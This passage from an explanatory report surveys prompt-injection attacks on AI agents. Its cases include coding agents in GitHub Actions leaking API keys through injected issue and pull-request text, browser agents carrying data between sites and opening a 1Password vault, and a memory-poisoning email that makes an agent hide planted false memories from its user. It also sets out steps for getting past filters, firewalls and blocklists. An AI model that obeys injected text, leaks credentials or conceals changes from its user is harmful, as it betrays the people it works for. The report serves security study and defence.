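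This doesn't refute the prediction, because Google's defences were not the exact set that Nassi and colleagues assessed. Both sets include confirmations, but in the researchers' set the assistant also works through each request twice, once with the outside data and once without, and asks the user to confirm if the results differ. Google didn't mention such a comparison in its statement. The comparison might have caught the notification attack, since without the message Gemini would have had no reason to open a window. But Gemini would then have asked the user to confirm, and Yair had found a way to fake a confirmation.

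The months of preparation also protect people less than the score suggests, because only the first attacker has to do that work. Anyone who gets the finished message can use it the same day. In this case, Google confirmed a fix more than six months before SafeBreach published the details, and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no sign of real attacks.

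### When the television sounds like a command

An assistant with a camera and a microphone can also make mistakes with no attacker involved, such as taking a line from a film, a conversation between two people or some text on a screen as a command. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 17 short video clips that they scripted and acted. Each clip came with a possible action, such as turning off a light or sending an emergency alert, and the system had to carry it out, block it or ask the user. In 14 clips the right choice was not to act. The other three showed two genuine commands and a real fall.

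The researchers compared AI models with simple detectors that react to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen. They wrote down what a typical detector would do in each of the 17 clips rather than running one. They expected it to act on every clip, which would be right for the three real cases and wrong for the other 14. A real detector would also sometimes fail to react.

The AI models made the opposite mistake. A model that saw only the video carried out at most one of the 14 unwanted actions, but none of the three that it should have. When it was also given a transcript of the speech, it carried out four unwanted actions and still no correct ones. A smaller model, which processed sound directly, asked the user about almost everything. It changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers ran it five times, which suggests that it wasn't asking out of caution. Only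 one of the nine setups carried out a real command, and it used a third model to judge between two others.

All nine setups missed the fall, though some of them asked the user a question, which Zhang and colleagues count as a failure to act. That is a little strict, because asking someone on the floor whether they need help is reasonable, provided that the system calls for help when nobody answers.

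Overall accuracy does not show any of this. A system that never acted would be right in 14 of the 17 clips, or 82 percent, and the most accurate setup never acted. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a motion sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms, but they have not built such a system.

The pilot is too small to give a failure rate for anyone's home. It has only three real cases, so each one changes a model's success rate by 33 percentage points. The clips are not a random sample of home life, but even if they were, a model that failed all three could have a true success rate as high as 63 percent, and one that made no mistakes on the other 14 could still act wrongly up to 19 percent of the time, both at the 95 percent confidence level. The study did not test Gemini or Alexa+, and only three of its clips involve a television or a screen that seems to give an order.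 It does show that a test of home assistants should include some commands they ought to obey, because otherwise an assistant that does nothing may look the safest.

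## How do coding agents come to leak API keys?

The attacks on Gemini worked only after the victim had asked about a calendar or some notifications, but a coding agent on a public software project may start without anyone asking it anything. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, a stranger can file a bug report, which can automatically start an agent with access to the project's API keys.

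### Where the keys are

Developers try not to write API keys into a program's code, because anyone who can read the code could copy them. They usually put a key in a configuration file or an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. If that program starts another, the second normally gets a copy of the same variables.

API keys are also found in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A project's maintainers store secrets with GitHub and write a workflow, a file that lists jobs and the events that start them. The event might be a new issue (a bug report or request), a comment, or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub then starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to do the jobs. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may receive secrets including cloud credentials, tokens for publishing software, API keys for other companies' services,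 and a GitHub token that gives access to the project's repository, where its code is stored.

A traditional workflow runs the same tests or builds the same program each time, whereas an agent in a workflow chooses its next step from what it reads. Like any other program on the runner, the agent inherits the environment variables that the workflow gives it. At least one of these is usually valuable, because it holds the API key that the agent needs to use and pay for its model.

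Maintainers may not know every place a secret is stored. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on real GitHub runners and found that the standard step for copying a repository to the runner also saves the GitHub token in a settings file inside the copy. An agent allowed to read the project's files could find it there. Changing one line in the workflow stops the step from saving the token.

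Withholding secrets from the commands an agent runs may not be enough either. Anthropic's Claude Code ran shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment without the secrets. But Microsoft found that Claude Code's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, which still had them. In a lab test, injected text made the agent read its own Anthropic API key and output it in an altered form that GitHub's scanner for leaked keys did not recognise. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive system files on May 5, 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the problem.

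### How a stranger's text reaches the agent

An agent that reviews code or sorts bug reports has to process text from outside the project. Some workflows insert the title of an issue or pull request directly into the agent's prompt, while others have the agent fetch the text with a tool. Either way, the text becomes part of the agent's context.

Injected text can also do damage after the agent has finished. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which covers 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguishes text that influences the agent directly from text that influences a later script through the agent's output. An agent with harmless tools can therefore be dangerous if the next step in the workflow uses its output without checking it.

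People may not see the instruction, because GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays an issue. The agent receives the raw text, including the comments. Microsoft began its research after seeing such attempts in public repositories that used agents from several companies.

GitHub's code search gives a rough idea of how common these agents are. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. Many of these workflows may accept requests only from trusted people, so the figures don't show how many are vulnerable.

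### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that the same kind of injection could steal keys from three companies' agents. In *Comment and Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) named the attack after "command and control", the channel criminals use to direct hijacked computers. He found the problem in Anthropic's agent first, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the other two.

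| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | What leaked | Where it appeared | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | A comment and the workflow's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and its comments | Gemini API key | A public comment | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including two GitHub tokens and a Copilot token | A file in a pull request | $500 |

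Anthropic's reviewer is meant to check proposed changes for security problems. Its software put the pull request's title into the prompt without checking it, placed no limits on the agent's tools, and passed every environment variable to the agent. Guan's title made the agent list the machine's running programs and their environment variables. The agent then posted the keys it found in its review, as if they were a security finding.

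The attacker didn't need a server to collect the keys, because the agent's normal work includes writing to GitHub. The agent posts reviews as comments and submits code changes as pull requests, and on a public project anyone can read both. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar websites would not stop this, since the agent needs access to GitHub to do its job. Keys written to the workflow's log are even less likely to be noticed, because few people look at the log and the keys don't appear in the discussion.

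GitHub had given Copilot three extra protections, and Guan got past all of them. One removed secrets from the agent's commands, but other processes on the same machine still had the secrets. Another scanned outgoing changes for the usual patterns of GitHub tokens but missed an encoded copy. The third, a firewall, allowed traffic to GitHub.

For the Copilot attack to work, a maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but the maintainer saw only a harmless request for debugging. The other two agents can start automatically when someone opens an issue or a pull request.

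### The vendors' replies

Anthropic rated the flaw in its reviewer 9.4 out of 10, or "critical", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added security advice to the documentation and blocked the command he had used. Guan replied that other commands could get the same information, and that listing the few tools an agent may use would be safer than blocking dangerous ones individually.

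Google accepted the report on its agent. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had designed it to keep these secrets from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but described the problem as a known limitation of the design.

None of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* pointed out that this left people on older versions unaware of the risk. (Microsoft owns GitHub.)

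It seems Anthropic and GitHub should have disclosed the problem, which Anthropic itself had rated critical, even if they could argue that the attack exposed a limit of the design rather than an ordinary bug. Maintainers who knew about it could have switched the agent off or removed some of its tools, even without a complete fix. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both received CVEs for related flaws that became public in June.

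### What GitHub withholds from outsiders

GitHub blocks many of these attacks by default because it gives no stored secrets to workflows started by a pull request from a fork, which is a copy of a project. Outsiders usually have to work from a fork because they cannot edit the project directly. Guan acknowledges that this limits the attack, since a malicious title from a stranger would normally not expose an Anthropic key.

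However, an agent that needs a stored key to call its model can't review the pull request if the key is withheld. A project that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions therefore has a reason to use a different trigger, which does provide secrets. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch the trigger in Google's standard workflow in this way before they could steal a Gemini API key through a pull request from a fork.

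The rule about forks also doesn't cover issues. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public projects, and a workflow that starts in response can have access to the project's secrets. By default, Claude Code's action responds only to people who can edit the repository. Maintainers can turn this restriction off, although Anthropic's documentation calls that risky.

RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues had the protection turned off. Many projects had copied the example and so had the same problem. Even with the protection on, some workflows accepted requests from any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create.

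RyotaK worked out that an attacker could use such an app to take over the repository for Claude Code's action. Malicious code added there would spread to the projects that used the action. Anthropic stopped accepting apps by default within four days, but it fixed the other problems in several rounds between February and April. It rated the flaws 7.8 and paid $4,800 in total.

### The August 2026 findings

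In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. He had tested each agent in its default configuration against its maker's own repository. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the companies therefore couldn't blame a customer's settings. The companies had fixed all the flaws by the time of the talk.

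Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each new one after Anthropic had fixed the last. First, Claude Code made 23 checks on a command and treated one part of it as harmless text, but the program that received the command treated that part as the name of another program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line, but Meged got secrets out through read commands that needed no approval.

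The last flaw is CVE-2026-54316. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages had automatic approval for every address on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. By choosing which files the agent requested, an attacker could encode a secret in the public download counts without the agent posting it anywhere. OSV rates the severity as medium (6.0), and version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw.

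A flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537, received the maximum CVSS severity score of 10. An attacker could use a settings file to run code on the machine before the sandbox started, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives a score of 7.8 under an older version of CVSS, so the 10 is partly a result of the scoring method. According to Google's advisory, which appears in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, the flaw arose because Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in during unattended runs, including any settings there. Google changed this rule, although the change could break some customers' existing workflows.

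OpenAI's workflow ran its coding agent, Codex, twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. Injected text could make Codex write instructions into AGENTS.md during the first run. Codex treats that file as guidance from the project's owners, so it would follow the instructions in the second run. OpenAI separated the two runs. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

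The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the two flaws with CVE numbers when it assessed them in June, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) and *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). It judged that attackers could automate the Gemini attack and gain total control, but that the Claude Code attack would be hard to automate and have only a partial impact.

### Was the model or the software at fault?

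These flaws depended on the model in different ways. In the Hugging Face attack, the model had to follow an injected instruction, and then the surrounding software let the data out. In the Gemini attack that INCIBE describes, a settings file caused the software to run the attacker's code. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests might help with the Claude Code flaw, but would do little about the Gemini one.

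Isbarov and colleagues tested the two kinds of fault separately. They put the same malicious instructions in the description of a pull request and in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which developers use to tell an agent how to work on their project. A pull request can add or change such a file, and in the tested workflows, the software loaded the outsider's version as though the project's owners had written it.

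Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack in the description but followed both attacks in the file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in both places, which shows that a model can sometimes make up for software that trusts the wrong file. Among the seven models that followed at least one attack in the file, the same text worked in the file but failed in the description in 10 of 14 comparisons.

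The refusals are uncertain because the researchers ran each attack only five times. An attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43 percent. The difference between the two places is better supported because it appeared across several models. The attacks through CLAUDE.md also worked every time on GitLab and Hugging Face.

Testing a model in a simulation can completely miss the software's role in a leak. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with three simulated benchmarks on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked on real runners. One benchmark missed 10 of those 14, and the other two missed all of them. In one case, the model followed the injected instruction, but the simulated machine had no saved GitHub token for it to find, so the benchmark recorded the attack as a failure.

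### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding tool whose makers have reported 5 million installations. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish a tampered version of its command-line program. The theft probably began with the title of a GitHub issue.

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. The only secrets directly available to Claude were an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token with limited permissions, so the obvious risk was a large bill for AI use.

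The security researcher Adnan Khan found that the risk was much greater. Khan, in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from the title to the credentials for publishing Cline:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a software package.
2. The agent installs the package, which automatically runs the attacker's code. The model has no chance to inspect the code first.
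3. The code replaces files in the project's cache, where workflows keep downloaded software to save time.
4. That night, the workflow that publishes Cline's test version loads the altered files.
5. The files steal the publishing credentials and send them to the attacker.

The two workflows shared a cache. Willison explains that both stored the software Cline depends on under the same name, so one workflow could change what the other loaded. The credentials for the test version also worked for publishing the version most people use.

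The researcher, Khan, tested the injection on his own copy of the repository with his own API key, and the agent ran his code in every attempt. He reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026, and followed up three times without getting a useful answer. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow that day.

Khan had also been watching Cline's public workflow records. Between January 31 and February 3, he saw failures of a kind that his own cache-attack tool can leave behind. The tool was public, so somebody else could have used it. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan told the company, which replied the next day that it had revoked all of them.

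Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an unknown person used the token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, marked the tampered one as deprecated and revoked the right token.

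Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, but the same access could have delivered software that stole passwords from developers' computers. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a security company's blog post, puts the number of affected machines at 4,000. The post is not reliable in every detail, because it says Cline discovered on February 11 that it had deleted the wrong token, when the company was still telling Khan that every token was revoked.

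SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The issue workflow is the most obvious route, and the failures Khan saw are consistent with it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure, but that was when the attacker used the token. Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow by then, so the theft probably happened earlier.

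### What a stolen key is worth

To steal a project's keys, an attacker needs a GitHub account and a workflow that gives an agent both text from outsiders and a secret. An open-source project's workflow file is public, so the attacker can check its triggers and tools beforehand. The value of the attack depends on which key the agent can reach.

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | What remains after the owner revokes it |
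|---|---|---|
| API key for an AI model | Run the model at the owner's expense and reach any data that the key opens | The bill, and any copied data |
| GitHub token that can edit a repository | Change the project's code and workflows | Any changes that nobody has noticed |
| Token for publishing software | Release a tampered version to the project's users | The copies that people have already installed |

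The last of these can be worth the most, because one token may give access to thousands of other people's computers. Those computers may hold more credentials, which the attacker can steal in turn.

An attacker can also run up a bill without stealing a key. Each pull request that starts an agent costs the owner money, and Isbarov and colleagues found that this kind of attack still worked after they removed the agent's tools. A spending limit on the API key would reduce the loss whether or not the key is stolen.

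A thief can use a key as soon as it appears in a comment or log. If the failures in late January and early February were the theft, the Cline attacker seems to have waited about two weeks before the tampered release. That delay may not be typical, and the owner can't control it. The owner also may not get a warning, since Microsoft and Guan both got keys past GitHub's scanner by changing the keys' form.

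Revoking a key stops further use of it, but Cline revoked the wrong one, which left the attacker with a working token for eight days after the company thought it had dealt with the problem. A maintainer can avoid this by checking afterwards that the service rejects the old key. The maintainer also needs to disable the vulnerable workflow first, because otherwise the agent will inherit the new key and may leak that too.

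The maintainer should replace every secret that was on the runner, even if only one appeared in public. If one of them is a publishing token, the maintainer also needs to check recent releases and warn users. People who installed Cline 2.3.0 still had OpenClaw on their computers after the token stopped working, and had to remove it themselves.

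## How do browser agents and personal assistants give away passwords and keys?

The agents on GitHub could leak only the secrets on the runner, but an agent in someone's web browser can use every site where that person is logged in. These sites may include their email, bank and password manager, so an attacker who controls the agent may not need to steal a password.

Some of these agents come with their own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Others work inside an ordinary browser, such as Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which is an extension (a small program the user adds to the browser).

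### How an agent carries data between sites

Every modern browser enforces the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading pages that belong to another. This lets people safely keep their bank's page open next to a stranger's. Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number all match.

The policy restricts only scripts, so a user can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into a forum. An agent can do the same by reading the bank's page into its context, then opening the forum and typing the number. The policy doesn't apply because no script has crossed from one site to the other.

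In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). They embedded a page from one site in a page from another, as many sites do with adverts, and asked each agent about the outer page. Four agents also read the embedded page: Atlas in its Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Atlas and Claude could even read a password that the user had typed into a form, although the screen showed it only as dots. Firefox had the most cautious design. Its agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it.

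The researchers then made Atlas carry text between the two sites in both directions. Carrying text from the outer page to the embedded one is more worrying, because a malicious advert on an email site could steal the user's messages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

The researchers did not try hard to overcome the agents' resistance to following a page's instructions. They tested it by asking each agent to do what the page said. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack, which was accurate at the time. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings, and the other three companies had not replied when the paper came out.

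*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often injections succeeded. In each run, the agent first did a task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then did another task on a page such as a Reddit thread or a Google Form, where the attacker had written a request for that information. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

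Atlas leaked it in 99 of 150 runs, or 66 percent. Comet leaked it in 61 percent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model and 67 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers wrote the injected text for these runs by hand. They also had a program improve the text over several rounds, but tried this only on open-source agents, where the leak rates generally rose.

The type of page also mattered. Atlas leaked the information in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms but in 12 of 30 on GitHub. The attacker controlled the whole form, and an agent may also treat a form's request for personal details as normal.

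Most of the pages were imitations with invented data, so the rates on live websites may differ. But BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, still leaked data in 40 to 100 percent of runs on saved copies of real pages, depending on the model and the sites. It also leaked data with no attacker involved. When one page contained another and the user asked it to write a summary of everything into a text box, BrowserOS copied the private data into the box every time.

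The attack relied on information already in the agent's history. Starting a new conversation after the agent visits the bank's page should therefore help, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats. A new conversation also doesn't stop an agent from opening the bank's page again.

### Which combinations lead to theft

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a security company's analysis from January 2026, traces how data moves between outside content, the agent's context and the sites where the user is logged in. It distinguishes four flows:

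- **Injection:** outside content enters the agent's context.
- **Context in:** private data from the user's sites enters the context.
- **Reverse context in:** the agent uses something in its context to change the user's sites or browser, for example by logging in.
- **Context out:** the agent sends something from its context to the outside, usually in a web request.

A browser agent needs most of these to be useful, so none of them is unusual. The harm depends on which ones an attacker can combine.

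| Flows combined | Harm | What Trail of Bits demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Injection alone | False answers | The agent said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon |
| Injection and reverse context in | The user unknowingly works in the attacker's account | A request to summarise a page made the agent log the user into that account |
| Injection and context out | Theft of the conversation | The agent put the user's name in a web address and opened it |
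| Injection, context in and context out | Theft from other sites | The agent read a page with the user's login and sent out a name from it |

The last combination is Willison's lethal trifecta, with the user's logged-in sites as the source of private data. The second combination can also expose secrets, even though the agent doesn't read any. A user who mistakes the attacker's account for their own may type private information or upload files there, and the attacker can read them later.

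An attacker may not need the agent to visit a second site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages and sent them to the attacker. The private data and the attacker's text were on the same site, so the same-origin policy would not have separated them even if it had applied to the agent.

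Trail of Bits recommends extending the policy to agents. An agent that had read content from one origin could send requests only to that origin, and an agent that had read content from several could send none. This would stop the attacks that used an outside server, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two shops and then placing an order. It would not fully solve the Instagram problem either, because the agent could send the stolen data to the attacker in an Instagram chat.

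Wang and colleagues built a less strict version for BrowserOS. It tracks where each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes that data on a different site. Leaks in their benchmark fell to zero, and tasks took 2 to 6 percent longer. The user still has to notice when a request for approval should be refused.

Trail of Bits did not name the companies whose browsers it tested because they declined to coordinate the disclosure. Customers therefore can't tell whether they were at risk or whether anyone has fixed the problems.

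### A password the model never sees

One way to protect a password is to keep it out of the model's context. Browser Use, a popular open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser, did this by giving the model placeholders instead of the username and password the user supplied. When the model typed a placeholder into a page, the program replaced it with the real value.

*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) showed that a model can give away a password it has never seen. The program gives the model placeholders instead of the username and password, and inserts the real values whenever the agent uses them. The researchers asked the agent to read the issues in a GitHub repository, one of which contained instructions to visit another site and submit all the placeholders there. An agent that follows those instructions can send the real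 username and password to the attacker's site. The researchers rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

Browser Use also let users list the sites that the agent could visit. The demonstration did not use this list, but the researchers found a flaw in it. The program checked the wrong part of some web addresses, so an agent could visit a forbidden site that appeared to be an allowed one. The researchers rated this flaw, CVE-2025-47241, 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The developers fixed it in version 0.1.45.

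The fix made the list work as intended, but it doesn't help users who don't set one up. Tying each password to its site would protect more people, since the program could then refuse to enter a GitHub password anywhere else. Password managers already work this way when they fill in a login form, but that protection depends on the agent not being able to open the password manager itself.

### From a calendar invitation to a password vault

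In March 2026, the security company Zenity published attacks in which Comet did open one. It calls this family of attacks PleaseFix. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the target is a user of 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity the previous September. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation. The meeting details are at the top, and the instructions for the agent are much further down, where the user is unlikely to look.
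2. The user asks Comet to deal with the invitation.
3. Comet follows the instructions to 1Password's website. The 1Password extension in the browser is unlocked, so the site signs the user in automatically.
4. Comet searches for an entry, reveals its password and reads it.
5. Comet opens a web address that belongs to the attacker and contains the username and password.
6. Comet returns to the calendar and reports that it has finished the task.

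The whole attack can happen in a side panel while the user looks at the calendar. Zenity calls it "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything more after asking Comet to handle the meeting. The victim must also have unlocked 1Password recently, but in the setup Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.

A longer version of the attack took over the whole 1Password account. Signing in on a new device requires both the account password and a long code called a Secret Key. Comet changed the password to one the attacker had chosen, then copied the account's email address and Secret Key from a recovery document and sent them to the attacker. A second login step, such as a code from the user's phone, would have kept the attacker out of the account, but it would not have stopped Comet from reading passwords in a vault that was already open.

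Zenity reported the attack to both companies on November 3, 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that it was not a vulnerability in its product. That is partly reasonable, because 1Password's encryption worked and a logged-in user's browser made the requests. In January 2026, 1Password still published an advisory and offered settings that turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before filling in a password. Zenity says using both settings would have prevented the attack.

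Perplexity improved its detection of injected text, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from chosen sites. Blocking is the strongest protection because it works even if the model is following the attacker's instructions. But users had to turn on that option and both of 1Password's settings themselves, so anyone who kept the defaults remained at risk. It seems safer to block the agent from password managers by default, since few people need an agent to browse their vault.

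A block also has to cover every way to reach what it protects. In a related attack, Comet read files on the user's computer and sent them out. Perplexity responded by blocking the agent's access to local files, but Zenity's researchers got past the block twice by writing the file addresses differently, according to the company's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

### Email as a way into other accounts

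SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two more attacks that Zenity published in August 2026. In one, the victim asks Claude for Chrome to summarise their latest emails. Hidden instructions in a malicious email make Claude run the attacker's code in the browser while the victim is logged in. The code can copy the victim's emails and share every file in their Google Drive with the attacker.

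The attacker can also take over accounts whose passwords are not in the mailbox. The attacker asks Slack or X for a sign-in code or a password reset, which the company emails to the victim. Claude watches for the message and passes the code to the attacker. An agent that can read someone's email can therefore give an attacker access to many of that person's other accounts.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* explains that the attack also worked in the mode where Claude for Chrome should ask before acting. Claude could run code on a page without the approval it normally needs for each site. Anthropic received the reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative". SecurityWeek reported in August that the problem was still unpatched.

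The other attack began with a comment on X. The user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, and the comment sent Atlas to the attacker's page. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser, read the victim's contacts and sent each of them a phishing message. This was a complete injection attack, which OpenAI had found missing from Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's findings in January 2026, but SecurityWeek reported that these flaws were also still unpatched in August and had no easy fix, because the attack uses the agent's main function.

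These weaknesses extend beyond a few products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into bypassing their guardrails. The attack, which LayerX named BioShocking, worked on six products and took credentials from a GitHub repository where the user was logged in. The developer's own browser session was enough for this attack, whereas the attacks on coding agents needed a workflow with access to a secret.

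### When another extension gives the order

Claude for Chrome has also had flaws that could be exploited without prompt injection. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start one of nine tasks built into Claude for Chrome, including tasks that read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Anthropic itself wrote the instructions in these tasks. According to TechRadar, the malicious extension only had to simulate a click on Claude's website, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person had clicked.

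The extension must already have permission to run code on that website. In Claude's default mode, the user also sees a box asking for approval, according to The Hacker News (2026). If the user has let Claude act without asking, the task runs without showing the box. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold considers the flaw high in severity in the default mode and critical when Claude can act without asking.

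An earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, let other extensions send Claude any request they liked. In May, Anthropic limited them to the fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that this fix did not change who could make requests. Manifold reported the remaining gap on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and later closed it as resolved, but the gap was still there in version 1.0.80, which came out on July 7.

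Another flaw, ShadowPrompt, worked without a malicious extension. Claude for Chrome accepted prompts from any address ending in claude.ai, not just the main site. The security company Koi found that a hidden frame on a malicious page could use this to take over the agent. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that an attacker could have stolen access tokens for Gmail, read files in Google Drive and sent emails as the victim, who only had to visit the page. Anthropic patched the flaw.

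Malicious extensions are a problem for other agents besides Claude. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reported in September that they could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. An extension with enough permissions could already read web pages before browsers had agents, but by manipulating an agent it may also gain access to sites and actions that its own permissions don't cover.

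### Assistants with access to a whole computer

A browser agent normally works only on websites, but some programs on a developer's computer are controlled through web pages. These programs often trust any request from the same machine. Zenity used Comet to reach such a program and gained full control of the computer.

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that somebody installed on developers' computers through the tampered version of Cline, can have this kind of access from the start. It runs on the user's machine and, depending on how the user sets it up, may be able to read files, run commands, and use chat and email accounts along with their API keys. An attacker who controls it may therefore get passwords, keys and private conversations in one place.

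An add-on for a personal assistant can contain instructions for the model as well as code. The assistant is supposed to follow these instructions because the user chose to install the add-on, so an attacker who writes one doesn't need to hide orders in a meeting title or a web page. Unless the assistant limits what each add-on can do, a weather add-on can access the same files and keys as the assistant.

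Incoming messages are a risk even if the user installs nothing. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, a paper posted in July 2026, studied how a single email could affect an assistant with long-term memory. The main target, OpenClaw, stores standing instructions and what it has learned about the user, according to CybersecAsia. The email made the agent save false information, hide the change from the user and later rely on that information.

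The researchers call the method MemGhost. Forkast reports that it succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5 percent) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4 percent) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a set of tools for developers. An attempt counted as a success only if it got through the whole sequence, so getting the agent to save the text was not enough.

An attacker can use a false memory to steal a key only if the memory later causes the agent to send the key out. It could be a false note that the user keeps backups at a certain address, for example, though the agent would also need permission to send files there. Planted text can stay inactive until the user mentions a subject such as tax, and then make the agent send out what the user wrote.

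This makes the attack harder to clean up than an injection on a web page. Starting a new conversation clears the page from the agent's context, but OpenClaw reloads its memory. Deleting the email doesn't help either, because the false information is now in the assistant's own files. The user would have to find and remove the entry, which the attacker's email instructed the agent not to mention.

### Strangers on a public page, or one person by message

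An attacker can put the instructions on a public page and wait for someone's agent to read them, or send them to a specific person.

| Part | Public page | Message to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | Someone who knows the victim's email address or username |
| Entry point | A website, a comment on X or a GitHub issue | An email, a calendar invitation or a direct message |
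| Access needed | The agent can use a site where many people are logged in | The agent can read the message and reach the account that the attacker wants |
| User's part | Give the agent a task that leads it to the page | Ask for a summary or for help with an invitation |
| Gain | Data or accounts from whoever comes | The passwords, files or accounts of a particular person |

An attacker who puts instructions on a public page can't choose the victims and doesn't know which sites they use, so it makes sense to target a widely used service, as Zenity did with WhatsApp. Many visitors won't have an agent, and others won't ask it to do anything on that page. A popular page can make up for this, since one comment may reach thousands of people.

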